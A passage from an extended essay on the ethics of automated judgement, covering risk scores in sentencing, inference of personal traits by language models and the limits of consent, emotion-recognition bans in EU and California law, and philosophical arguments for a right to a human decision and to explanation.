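The rule is also hard to follow in a close case. If a judge leans towards probation until she sees the score, and then chooses prison, the score has decided the sentence even if she can list five other reasons. If she ignores the score whenever it would change her mind, it has no use. The court's limits make more sense as a way to separate punishment from supervision. The severity of a punishment depends largely on what the offender did, which other offenders' conduct can't establish. A prediction has a proper role in deciding how closely to supervise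 him, because that depends on what he may do next. Jorgensen would still want to know what information went into the prediction. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether a parent has ever been in prison, which no defendant could have prevented.

### Would more data answer the complaint?

Huq's reply rules out a general right never to be judged by comparison with others, because no teacher or judge could respect it either. But it is still unfair to decide a question about someone by other people's conduct when evidence of her own could have settled it, if the deployer had that evidence or could reasonably have let her provide it. This complaint is strongest when the decision rewards or punishes something she has done. It is weak when an insurer sets a new driver's first premium, because the insurer has little else to go on and the driver's own record can soon replace the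 average.

Ofqual did offer exams that autumn. But according to Taylor, this wasn't an option for many pupils, because schools had been closed for so long and pupils had no guarantee that they could still take up their university places.

Collecting more data would help with Lippert-Rasmussen's version of the complaint, and it would have helped some of the pupils whom the model underrated. However, the model would still predict from other people. It would compare the exceptional pupil with people who resemble her more closely, and it would soon run out of such people. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each pupil allow 1,048,576 combinations, more than the 718,276 A-level entries in 2020, which means that many combinations would match nobody. The model would then have to assume that pupils with somewhat different records behave alike, which is what the exceptional pupil objected to.

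Collecting more data also burdens the person judged. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard requires whatever evidence is reasonably available, and that grows as tracking gets cheaper. Eidelson's could be more intrusive, because a deployer that wanted to give weight to someone's choices would have to watch her make them. An exam avoids most of this because it collects a few hours of evidence on a subject the pupil knows in advance and can prepare for. Software that logged her revision every evening for two years might give a fuller picture of how much she had learned, but she would be under assessment the whole time.

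## Does consent make it acceptable to watch people and infer their traits?

A pupil who does badly in exams might happily let software log her revision every evening. Her agreement seems to matter a lot, because a school that read the same logs in secret would clearly wrong her. But the logs would also show when she went to bed and which weeks she did nothing. A model trained on other pupils' logs might classify her as depressed, and it is doubtful whether she agreed to that.

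Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) write in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* that privacy protection had concentrated for 40 years on asking people for consent and making data anonymous. Both methods work better against an organisation that collects facts from people than against one that can infer facts nobody gave it.

### What software can infer

An inference here is a conclusion about someone that they never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager asking for sick leave. A language model can guess from that request her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

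The study that made the problem famous, by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in 2013, used the pages that over 58,000 Facebook users had "liked". *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports that it predicted sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. The predictions were less certain than that suggests, because the figure is roughly how often the model could tell which of two users had a trait when exactly one of them did. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay. A model of about that quality might flag 40 of them along with 190 of the other 950, so most of the men it flagged would be straight, and they too would be in danger in places where being gay is dangerous.

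Ten years later, language models could do this with ordinary writing and no special training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including income, age and place of birth. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' own careful guesses from the profiles about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. When one commenter complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", GPT-4 recognised a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

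In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), 465 Americans installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten of their photos. Language models then produced five inferences about each person, such as that someone took medication for ADHD. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. The models could choose what to guess, and some guesses were safe ones. But the models were open ones well behind today's best, and an advertising company would have far more than ten photos.

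Pseudonyms are also becoming less reliable protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users weren't hiding their identities, so the share would be lower among people who are, but a future employer could still identify someone who complained about an old boss under a made-up name.

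Chatbots can also keep notes on their users. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about users who donated their data. In 96% of cases, the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to store anything. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers used another language model to sort the memories, so these shares are approximate.

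### Can people know what they are agreeing to?

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Philosophers ask for much the same. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) connect respect for a person's autonomy to whether her consent is meaningful, what alternatives she has, what information she gets and how much control she has over her data.

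Consent isn't informed if people can't foresee what will be inferred about them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They noticed clues to location fairly well but mostly missed clues to occupation.

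Knowing about the risk didn't help much either. Participants were told which attribute a text revealed and tried to rewrite it to hide that attribute, but only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's under the same instructions. In one text, the writer said that people showed more respect when the writer was "driving them around", which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. The texts were synthetic, and people may take more care with their own secrets, but outside a study they would rarely be told which attribute their writing reveals.

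Informed consent is harder to get when the inferences come years after the post. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used date from 2012 to early 2016. No privacy notice at the time could have told commenters what GPT-4 would infer from their comments in 2023, because the companies didn't know either.

People are sometimes judged without being asked for consent. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who learned from a Red Cross rejection letter that a screening company had confused her with a woman of the same name facing drug charges in Illinois. She then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. American law lets such companies report on people without telling them if the companies follow strict procedures to keep their records complete and current, and some companies deny that the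 law covers them.

### Can people refuse?

A warehouse worker who refuses to carry a scanner is in practice refusing the job. A parent who needs childcare benefit can only claim it from the tax office. In both cases, a signature on a consent form shows that the person needed the money, but it is little evidence of whether she minded being watched. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, starts from the view that nobody should have to give up privacy to have a job.

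Under the GDPR, consent does not count as free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it, and European regulators doubt that employers can usually rely on workers' consent. But this gives workers limited protection, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. An employer can argue instead that monitoring serves its legitimate interests. The worker then has a right to object, but the employer doesn't need her agreement.

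Refusing to be tracked can fail to keep a person's traits private, even when nobody pressures her to accept. Suppose four drivers would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 if an insurer tracked them. The insurer knows the four scores but not who has which, so it treats each driver as a 60, the average. The best driver accepts a tracker to show she is better than that. The other three now average 50, so the driver who would score 70 accepts too. The remaining two average 40, so the driver who would score 50 accepts as well. The insurer can then infer that the last driver would score 30, although she never accepted a tracker.

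Economists call this unravelling. Three people agreed freely and gained by it, but together they removed the fourth person's privacy. In real life, unravelling usually stops earlier because some careful drivers dislike trackers and refuse them, and they then pay as if they were bad drivers.

### When other people disclose

A person's data can also expose people who were never given a choice. The Predictive Privacy Project describes how Facebook could train a model on a small share of users, say 5%, who state their sexual orientation, then use it to guess everyone else's from their likes.

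The same thing could happen with health. A shop might have 10,000 customers, 500 of whom tell it whether they have a certain illness. The shop might then notice that people with the illness tend to buy a particular mix of products.

| | The 5% who disclosed | The 95% who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500 | 9,500 |
| Buy the mix of products | 100 | 1,900 |
| Buy it and have the illness | 70 | about 1,330 |
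| Buy it and do not have the illness | 30 | about 570 |

The shop can count the patients in the left-hand column but can only estimate the number in the right-hand one. Even so, it can now treat 1,900 customers who didn't disclose as 70% likely to be ill. If they resemble the customers who did, about 1,330 of them are ill and 570 are not. But people who talk openly about an illness may also shop differently, and the shop would have no easy way to notice that its estimate was wrong.

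To protect herself, a customer who stays silent about her illness would also have to change what she buys. It would hardly help her if half of the 500 withdrew, because the shop would still have about 50 buyers to learn from, and the margin of error around its 70% estimate would grow only from about 9 percentage points to 13.

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a consenting few make the choice for everyone else. Their example is the American retailer Target, which searched purchase histories for early signs of pregnancy. Phones expose other people more directly. In the smartphone study, nearly a quarter of the inferences concerned "the user or someone close to them". A friend whose name appears beside an ultrasound appointment in someone's calendar was not asked for permission.

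### Judging the inference instead

Suppose a job applicant ticks a box allowing the employer to review "publicly available information". The employer's software then finds her posts in a patient forum and infers that she is prone to depression and will probably take a lot of sick leave.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued since 2013 that people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time. They deal with too many companies, and the harm often comes from combining data that seemed harmless when they shared it. But he is also wary of rules that make people's choices for them. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposes keeping consent but weakening it, so that ticking a box would give a company only a limited licence. The company would still owe duties such as loyalty and not exposing people to unreasonable risk. The applicant's tick would then be a poor defence for the employer, since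 she could hardly have expected this use. In *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues go further and want to rule out some uses even where a person has nominally consented.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. The applicant wrote for other patients, who read her posts to give and get support. Passing the posts to an employer breaks those terms, even though anyone could read the forum. Nissenbaum's view is close to Walzer's argument for keeping the spheres of life separate.

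People do seem to judge the use of their information by who receives it. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were more curious than upset, and generally accepted that the company running the chatbot would use the inferences. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps getting them. However, norms can follow bad practice. If every employer reads patients' forums for ten years, applicants may come to expect it. Nissenbaum's answer is to ask whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. Employers reading a patients' forum could fail that test by making patients afraid to use it.

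In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects the data people hand over better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They would require a company to justify an inference beforehand if it is invasive or damaging to reputation, hard to verify and used in important decisions. The company would have to show why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that its data and methods are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

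This proposal deals best with the failures of consent, because it doesn't depend on what the applicant knew or signed. It would also protect the shop's silent customers. Its weak point is the word "acceptable", which the company would interpret first, in its own favour. The reliability test also gives no protection against a model that is very good at detecting depression, so protection would depend mostly on relevance. An employer would need to explain why a guess about an illness belongs in a hiring decision.

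### The case for letting people agree

Many people gladly trade data for a benefit, and a ban would take that choice away. A young borrower with no credit history may want a lender to read her bank statements, because otherwise the lender will refuse her. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), earlier research has shown that language models can infer depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text. It would be alarming for an employer to do this, but someone who has been suicidal before may badly want her phone to detect the signs.

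The smartphone study gives this defence some support. Participants were comfortable with 66% of accurate inferences, compared with 27% of extremely inaccurate ones, which suggests that many people mind being misjudged more than being known. Also, 28% said they would not change the permissions they gave apps. However, the participants had volunteered to let researchers read their phones, so they may be more relaxed about privacy than most people.

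Still, after half an hour seeing what software could infer, 52% said they would change what they allowed. A defender of consent can fairly conclude that companies should show people examples of the inferences before asking for permission. Radway and colleagues recommend that phones warn users about likely inferences. Such warnings would make consent much better informed, but they wouldn't help a worker who can't refuse.

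It also wouldn't help people when others' disclosures expose them. For that reason, Mühlhoff (2022) argues in *Predictive privacy and collective data protection* that individuals should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose to data companies. This seems to restrict the wrong party. A patient who tells a company about her illness does nothing wrong, and she may need to tell it to get help. The company harms other patients when it uses her answer to guess things about them, so the law could limit the guessing and leave her free to speak.

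### What is an opt-out worth?

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. One exception is when a person explicitly consents, meaning she clearly states that she accepts such a decision. A deployer that relies on this exception must still let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Because her consent removes the general protection against being judged by software alone, everything that makes consent unreliable matters more here than it would if she were agreeing to receive a newsletter.

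For this consent to be free, applicants need another way to apply, usually a human assessment. Suppose the software passes 70% of suitable applicants and a human recruiter passes 80%, but the recruiter takes three weeks and the employer has filled 40% of the posts by then. A suitable applicant who chooses the recruiter has a 48% chance (80% of 60%) of passing while a post is still open. The employer can truthfully say that it offers a choice, but the delay leads almost everyone to choose the software.

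Applicants who choose the human route may also look suspicious to a recruiter who can see that they declined automated screening. If so, unravelling starts among applicants as it did among drivers. The same problem arises in the model that Jabarian and Reshidi built from the AI interview experiment, where employers learn something from an applicant's choice of interviewer. An opt-out is worth most when both routes take equally long and the decision-maker can't see which one the applicant used.

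California's consumer privacy law requires businesses to give equal service and prices to people who use their privacy rights, unless a difference in price is reasonably related to the value of their data. That exception is large, because an insurer would cite the value of the data to justify a discount for customers who accept tracking. From 1 January 2027, browsers must let Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data on every site with one click, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. This will make refusing much easier, but it won't stop a company from making inferences from data it already holds.

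### Inferences that consent cannot permit

A few laws forbid certain inferences even if the person consents. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a school can't use software that infers boredom from pupils' faces, even if every parent consents. The Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that such systems are unreliable and that workers and pupils have little power to resist them.

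The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it therefore doesn't cover software that looks for anger in the wording of an email. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera to detect a sleepy driver. But the guidelines define the exceptions to the ban narrowly, and an employer can't justify monitoring staff for burnout as a safety measure.

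California passed its own ban, AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, published on GovBuddy as *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). It contains no exception for consent.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
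|---|---|---|
| Settings | Work and education | Work |
| Job applicants | Covered, according to the Commission | Not mentioned |
| Emotions inferred from the wording of messages | Not covered | Apparently covered |
| Main exceptions | Medical and safety reasons | Some federally regulated aviation, space and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher | $500 per violation |

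The California law also states that it does not stop employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety". The version the Assembly committee analysed in April made clear that a safety tool still could not infer emotions. The final wording is looser, and an employer might argue that it permits a system that looks for angry workers in order to prevent violence.

The April version also covered independent contractors, restricted facial recognition and banned tools that infer whether workers are engaging in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. Cities and counties objected that the last rule might outlaw ordinary ID badges and chat software, because these passively record where workers are and when they are active. All three provisions were gone by September. AB 1883 doesn't forbid employers to use software to predict who will join a union, though doing so may still break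 other labour laws.

The argument from consent is weaker against these two laws than against most bans, because they restrict employers and, in Europe, schools, but leave people free to use the same technology for themselves. A call-centre worker who wants to know when she is getting stressed can wear a device that tells her, but she can't agree to let her manager read it. This also protects her colleagues, since a manager who had her readings would soon wonder why the others refused.

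## Is being judged by a machine wrong even when the machine is right?

European lawmakers banned emotion recognition at work partly because it is unreliable. That reason would disappear if the technology became reliable. Most complaints about automated judgement concern errors, bias or inconsistency, so better systems would resolve them too. To see whether anything else is wrong with automated judgement, suppose a court has tested a sentencing program for years against an excellent judge. The program takes a minute per case and always passes the sentence she would have passed.

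The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would not object to using a machine that reached the same verdicts as a human judge. He would let software replace judges once a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as human ones, because "what matters is the result, not the process". The philosopher John Tasioulas treats Volokh as one of his main opponents in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. If Tasioulas is right that the defendant loses something even when the verdicts match, that loss also counts in real courts, where the verdicts differ.

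### Weizenbaum's limit

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made an early version of the objection in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early conversation program, and he reflects on it in the book, as *The Limits of Computation* describes.

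The AI pioneer John McCarthy attacked the book in a review, and Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied that he could see no upper limit to a computer's intelligence. He explained his objection mainly through psychotherapy:

1. A computer learns about the world differently from a person, so in some human matters its intelligence will always be alien to ours.
2. Patients whom a computer treats will come to see themselves as mere objects.
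3. That is a serious harm even if their symptoms go away. Lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, at a price to the patient and to the surgeon.
4. So nobody should give a computer this task, however well it performs.

Step 2 is a prediction about how people react, and it may be wrong. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A defendant might also feel more like an object in front of a bored judge than in front of a screen. Weizenbaum's argument gives a reason to look beyond the immediate result, but it doesn't show that a correct machine verdict is wrong in itself.

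### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), offers an argument that does not depend on how the defendant feels. She starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for giving a person's standing as a person its due weight when deciding how to treat them. Nobody has to earn it, so a murderer has as strong a claim to it as anyone else. Her argument goes roughly like this:

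1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision could change someone's whole life, respect requires that a person who understands what it will mean for her makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. Some people owe this to particular others because of their role, as a judge does to a defendant and a doctor to a patient.
4. Software can't take responsibility, and it doesn't share the vulnerability that lets one person grasp what prison would be like for another.
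5. So a judge who merely passes on the program's sentence wrongs the defendant, even if the sentence is right.

Step 4 may look weaker as AI improves. Susienka accepts that some systems are agents in a basic sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Her stronger argument is that even a machine that could bear the moral weight would not have the obligations that people have to one another. If a friend promises to visit you in hospital and sends someone else who is better company, the friend has still broken the promise. But relying on step 3 narrows the argument, because many deployers have no such relationship with the people they judge.

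Susienka also thinks outsourcing diminishes the people who do it. A judge who has to impose a harsh mandatory sentence on the man in front of her may start to doubt the law. If a program imposes it, nobody has to ask whether the law is right, and citizens gradually lose the habit of taking responsibility for what their society does. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports this idea only weakly. Officials and judges saw what the recovery rule did to families, and the country's highest administrative court still accepted it until 2019. But the court did change its mind, while a program that copied its earlier judgments would presumably have kept applying the rule until somebody reprogrammed it.

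### Someone who can answer for the verdict

Tasioulas argues that software would fall short of the rule of law, even on a deliberately narrow version of that ideal that software ought to be good at meeting. In this version, laws are public, clear and stable, and officials decide cases by the laws they have announced. He argues that the rule of law exists to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and choose, and that this respect depends partly on how officials reach their decisions.

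Tasioulas thinks the person judged would lose, among other things, a genuine explanation. Researchers found that a program trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on whether there was snow in the picture. A sentencing program could similarly reach the right verdicts from irrelevant patterns, then produce an excellent legal opinion that had no influence on those verdicts. He calls this kind of justification "fool's gold".

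Justice Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, replies that juries give no reasons, yet the public accepts their verdicts. Getting a program to explain its verdicts is also partly an engineering problem. If the program in the example states the reasons that actually produced its verdict, this objection no longer applies to it.

Tasioulas's argument about answerability still does:

1. A judge can ask herself whether to uphold the law, and whether this verdict follows from it.
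2. Because she commits herself on both questions, she can take responsibility for the verdict, and the defendant can hold her to it.
3. Software can't step back from its task and commit itself to anything.
4. The people who designed and adopted it are responsible for the system in general, but none of them made the decision in this case.
5. So the defendant loses something of value, even if the verdict is right.

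Huq points out that people choose the data, the target variable and the threshold, so every automated judgement already involves human decisions. A right to a human decision must therefore be about when humans take part, and Huq asks why the timing should matter. Tasioulas answers, in step 4, that a designer who set a threshold two years ago can defend the threshold, but only someone who has considered this particular defendant can stand behind the verdict on him.

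The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would prefer the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders had noticed something real.

He also values reciprocity. Citizens use their reason to follow the law, officials use theirs to apply it, and a trial is a kind of dialogue between them. He compares this to a passage in Plato, where one doctor explains the illness to a free patient and wins his cooperation, while another gives orders to a slave and hurries off.

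Many real judges are more like the second doctor. Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That is a reason to keep judges and improve them, but it doesn't help a defendant whose judge never read his arguments.

### Could the judge stand in the dock?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for what is missing in the judge's own position. Their argument is roughly:

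1. In a democracy, judging people should be a form of self-rule, in which citizens judge one another.
2. A judge or juror who could one day be a defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I".
3. Software will never be a defendant.
4. So humans should keep some judgements for themselves, even if machines become better by every practical measure.

"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" suggests that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants. Its main example is the jury in a criminal trial, and its argument fits jurors better than many officials. A well-paid judge, for example, knows she is very unlikely to need the benefit she is refusing to someone else.

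In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve this in another way. For example, being subject to the law she applies may stop a judge from treating others more harshly than she would want a court to treat her. The program in the test case is never harsher than a good judge, so it doesn't need that restraint.

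Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, respond that role reversal makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. But the program would be lenient whenever the good judge was. Tasioulas points out that laws can also include grounds for leniency, as when a sentencing guideline takes account of repentance. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that leniency is mercy only when someone who could have been harsh decides not to be. That seems right, but the defendant gets the same shorter sentence and again lacks only a person who takes responsibility for it.

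### Huq's case against a general right

Yuval Shany writes in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that lawmakers who have adopted a right to a human decision give many reasons for it, from the danger of arbitrary power to software's lack of empathy. Huq sorts the possible justifications into four groups and thinks none of them supports a general right.

The first is accuracy. American courts promise each person a process that keeps mistakes acceptably rare, not a correct verdict. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, so accuracy will often be a reason to prefer the machine.

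The second group concerns the interests of the person judged, who may want to take part in the decision or explain something the machine missed. Huq doubts that taking part has much value apart from its effect on the result. A stranger who ranks people hurriedly, or dislikes them, can humiliate them in a way an impersonal program does not. Some people may hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody can claim mercy as a right because it is discretionary.

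A more serious objection is that people lose the chance to explain. A screening company confused Catherine Taylor with another woman, and she was refused housing help until one conscientious person looked into her file. Huq replies that a right to human review would also attract people the machine had correctly refused, and that reviewers can't reliably tell them from those it had wrongly refused.

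Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people and is wrong about 50 of them. Half of those 50 ask for a human review, and so do a tenth of the other 950, so there are 25 justified requests and 95 unjustified ones. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, she corrects 20 mistakes and makes 19 new ones. Huq concludes that the money for reviews would be better spent on improving the program. His argument is weaker if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. For example, getting 20 families the housing they are entitled to may well be worth giving housing to 19 who are not.

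The third group concerns how the state reaches its decisions. People may feel that a government should treat each person as an individual and act only for reasons. Huq replies to the first claim that human judgement relies on generalisations too. On the second, officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and a program also has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied in advance.

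The last group of arguments concerns effects on society. Requiring a human makes state power more expensive to use, which might be good when the state is using lethal drones. It might also limit the advantage that governments and large companies gain from having the most data, and leave room for the law to develop. Huq has some sympathy with these concerns but thinks an individual right is a poor way to address them, because it depends on scattered and often vulnerable people choosing to use it. He would rather rely on audits and other institutions.

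He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. This right would have helped Taylor only if it also covered the records about her, because a well-trained model given another woman's criminal charges will still give the wrong answer.

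Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than they seem to. Tasioulas writes mainly about appeal judges. Huq defends using machines for predictions, such as those made in bail decisions, but excludes decisions with an ethical element, which make up much of the courts' work. However, he bases that exclusion on what software can't do. He wrote in 2020, before language models could draft a passable legal opinion, so the exclusion now offers less protection against machine judgement.

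He also avoids relying on dignity, because people use the word in so many ways that it settles little without a fuller theory. Susienka supplies part of one, and only Huq's point about hurried or hostile officials really engages with it.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines that right in the GDPR and concludes that it has failed on all its aims, including accuracy and dignity. He wants the law to stop concentrating on the human in the loop and to involve people before, after and above the loop, which could mean consulting them before a deployer adopts a system or letting them challenge its results. This is a strong objection to a law that can be satisfied by having someone sign off on a machine's decision, but a weaker one to the moral claim that people are owed a human decision, since a legal right can fail to give people what they are owed.

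### Two minutes per file

An official who has eight hours for 240 files can spend two minutes on each. She makes every decision herself, but she can't bear the moral weight of 240 people's lives in a day, so by Susienka's standard she fails them almost as badly as a program would. According to the abstract of a talk on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, justifying the right "may give us considerably more than we bargained for". This looks like an example, because an argument from respect gives people a claim to someone's attention that many offices staffed entirely by humans already fail to meet.

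Spending 20 minutes on each file would take ten times as many officials, or the queue would grow. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who waits years for a decision may not feel respected just because a human will eventually make it. One solution is for officials to spend their time on the files that need it most. If a program could safely approve 200 of the 240 files, the official would have 12 minutes for each of the other 40. This seems acceptable on Susienka's view, because she is concerned with decisions that do someone grave harm, and an approval rarely does.

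A defendant who expects a prejudiced judge may prefer the program for a different reason. A judge who despises him actively denies him recognition respect, which is worse than software not offering it. Stern makes a similar point about countries where politicians influence the courts, though she adds that the politicians could influence the software too.

Susienka accepts that some people will want an AI judge and doesn't think we should stop them. The right therefore seems to be one that a person can waive. That fits her argument about respect for the defendant, but not her argument about the people who decide. If most defendants chose the program, judges would get out of practice and citizens would lose their sense of responsibility, and no defendant can accept those losses on everyone else's behalf.

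Machine judgement is hardest to object to when the machine does better than people. In the New York bail simulation, software would have jailed far fewer people than judges did without increasing crime. Someone jailed needlessly gains very little from the judge having agonised over the decision. Tasioulas accepts that better results can outweigh answerability, and Susienka accepts that a society might sometimes choose the machine, but neither explains how much accuracy is worth giving up for a human decision. Their arguments for choosing a human are strongest when the results are close.

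### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues' experiment with 1,919 American job seekers comes close to measuring such an exchange rate. Each participant made eight choices, and the researchers separately randomized each feature of the imaginary hiring systems, including whether a system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

Involving a human in the decision raised a system's chance of being picked by 27.2 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant.

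The study also tested why people want safeguards such as human re-review after a rejection. If re-review matters only because it corrects mistakes, people should value it more when there are more mistakes to correct. Suppose they expect it to overturn half of the wrongful rejections. It would then save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. A 20-point cut in the error rate was worth 28.5 points, so saving 10 more applicants in every 100 should raise the value of re-review by roughly 14 points. The actual change was close to zero, and the margin of error stayed within 3 points either way.

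Human involvement did not become more valuable as errors rose. Its effect was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest, though the drop was not significant under another statistical method.

These results suggest that applicants care about more than reducing mistakes, but there are other explanations. They may suspect that a company whose software has a 30% error rate won't handle appeals any better. They may also have counted each safeguard as a plus without thinking about how it would work. Participants slightly preferred a system in which AI advises a human to one in which AI screens people out first. That preference didn't grow with the error rate either, although only the advisory system lets a human see the applicants the AI would reject.

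Even a perfect survey could not establish that a right exists. If most applicants preferred recruiters of their own race, employers would still have no duty to provide them. A right can also exist when few people want to use it, and it may burden others, whereas the safeguards in this experiment imposed no burden. An average effect doesn't even show what most people prefer, because a minority with strong feelings can produce it.

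Surveys can test some of the claims that philosophers and lawyers make. Huq suspects that the demand for a human judge may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. The experiment shows that the preference is strong, at least in survey answers, but not whether it will last. If a machine verdict is disrespectful partly because people now see it that way, it may become less so as they get used to it.

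People may also accept a machine in one role but not another. In the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, but a human still decided whom to hire.

### Which decisions the arguments cover

Susienka expects the right to cover decisions about liberty, health and relationships, and would leave its exact limits to public debate. Her argument and Tasioulas's apply most clearly when the decision is grave, the decider already has a duty to the person it affects, and the decision judges something that person has done. Sentencing meets all three conditions. A decision to refuse life-saving treatment meets the first two. A doctor could use software to estimate the patient's chances, as long as she makes the decision and tells the patient herself.

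The arguments hardly apply to a speeding fine or a benefit payment set by a fixed formula. Nobody needs to take moral responsibility for a routine calculation, but someone should when the result would ruin a family, as happened under the Dutch recovery rule.

These arguments are also fairly weak for the first sift of job applications. A recruiter has no earlier relationship with the 750 people her software rejects, and one rejection rarely does serious harm, although rejection by every employer that uses the same tool might. The arguments therefore don't fully support the job seekers' wish for a human. They are stronger for dismissal, because the employer already has duties to the worker, her livelihood may depend on the job, and dismissing her for poor performance judges what she has done. An employer that can have people review only one of these decisions has more reason to choose dismissal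 than the first sift.

Bail is a harder case. The judge has a duty to the defendant and the decision is serious, but the decision also rests on a prediction, and better predictions could keep many people out of jail. A court could keep part of the gain in accuracy by letting the program release low-risk defendants on its own, while requiring a judge to decide before anyone is jailed.

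## What reasons and what appeal is the person judged owed?

Most decisions made by software are too small or too numerous for a judge to consider individually. A person may have no claim to a human decision when a formula rejects her loan application, but she can still ask why it did and what she can do about it.

### Why reasons matter

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives an influential defence of such a right based on informed self-advocacy, which is roughly people's ability to look after their own interests when they deal with an institution. An applicant who knows a lender's rules can plan around them, for instance by paying off a credit card before she applies. If she also knows how the lender applied those rules to her, she can notice if it broke them and complain.

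One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, whose case is also discussed in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026). Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software used his personality test results. He had bipolar disorder, although reports from earlier jobs suggested it had not affected his work. The case led to a discrimination lawsuit, which would have been very hard to bring without knowing that the test had counted against him.

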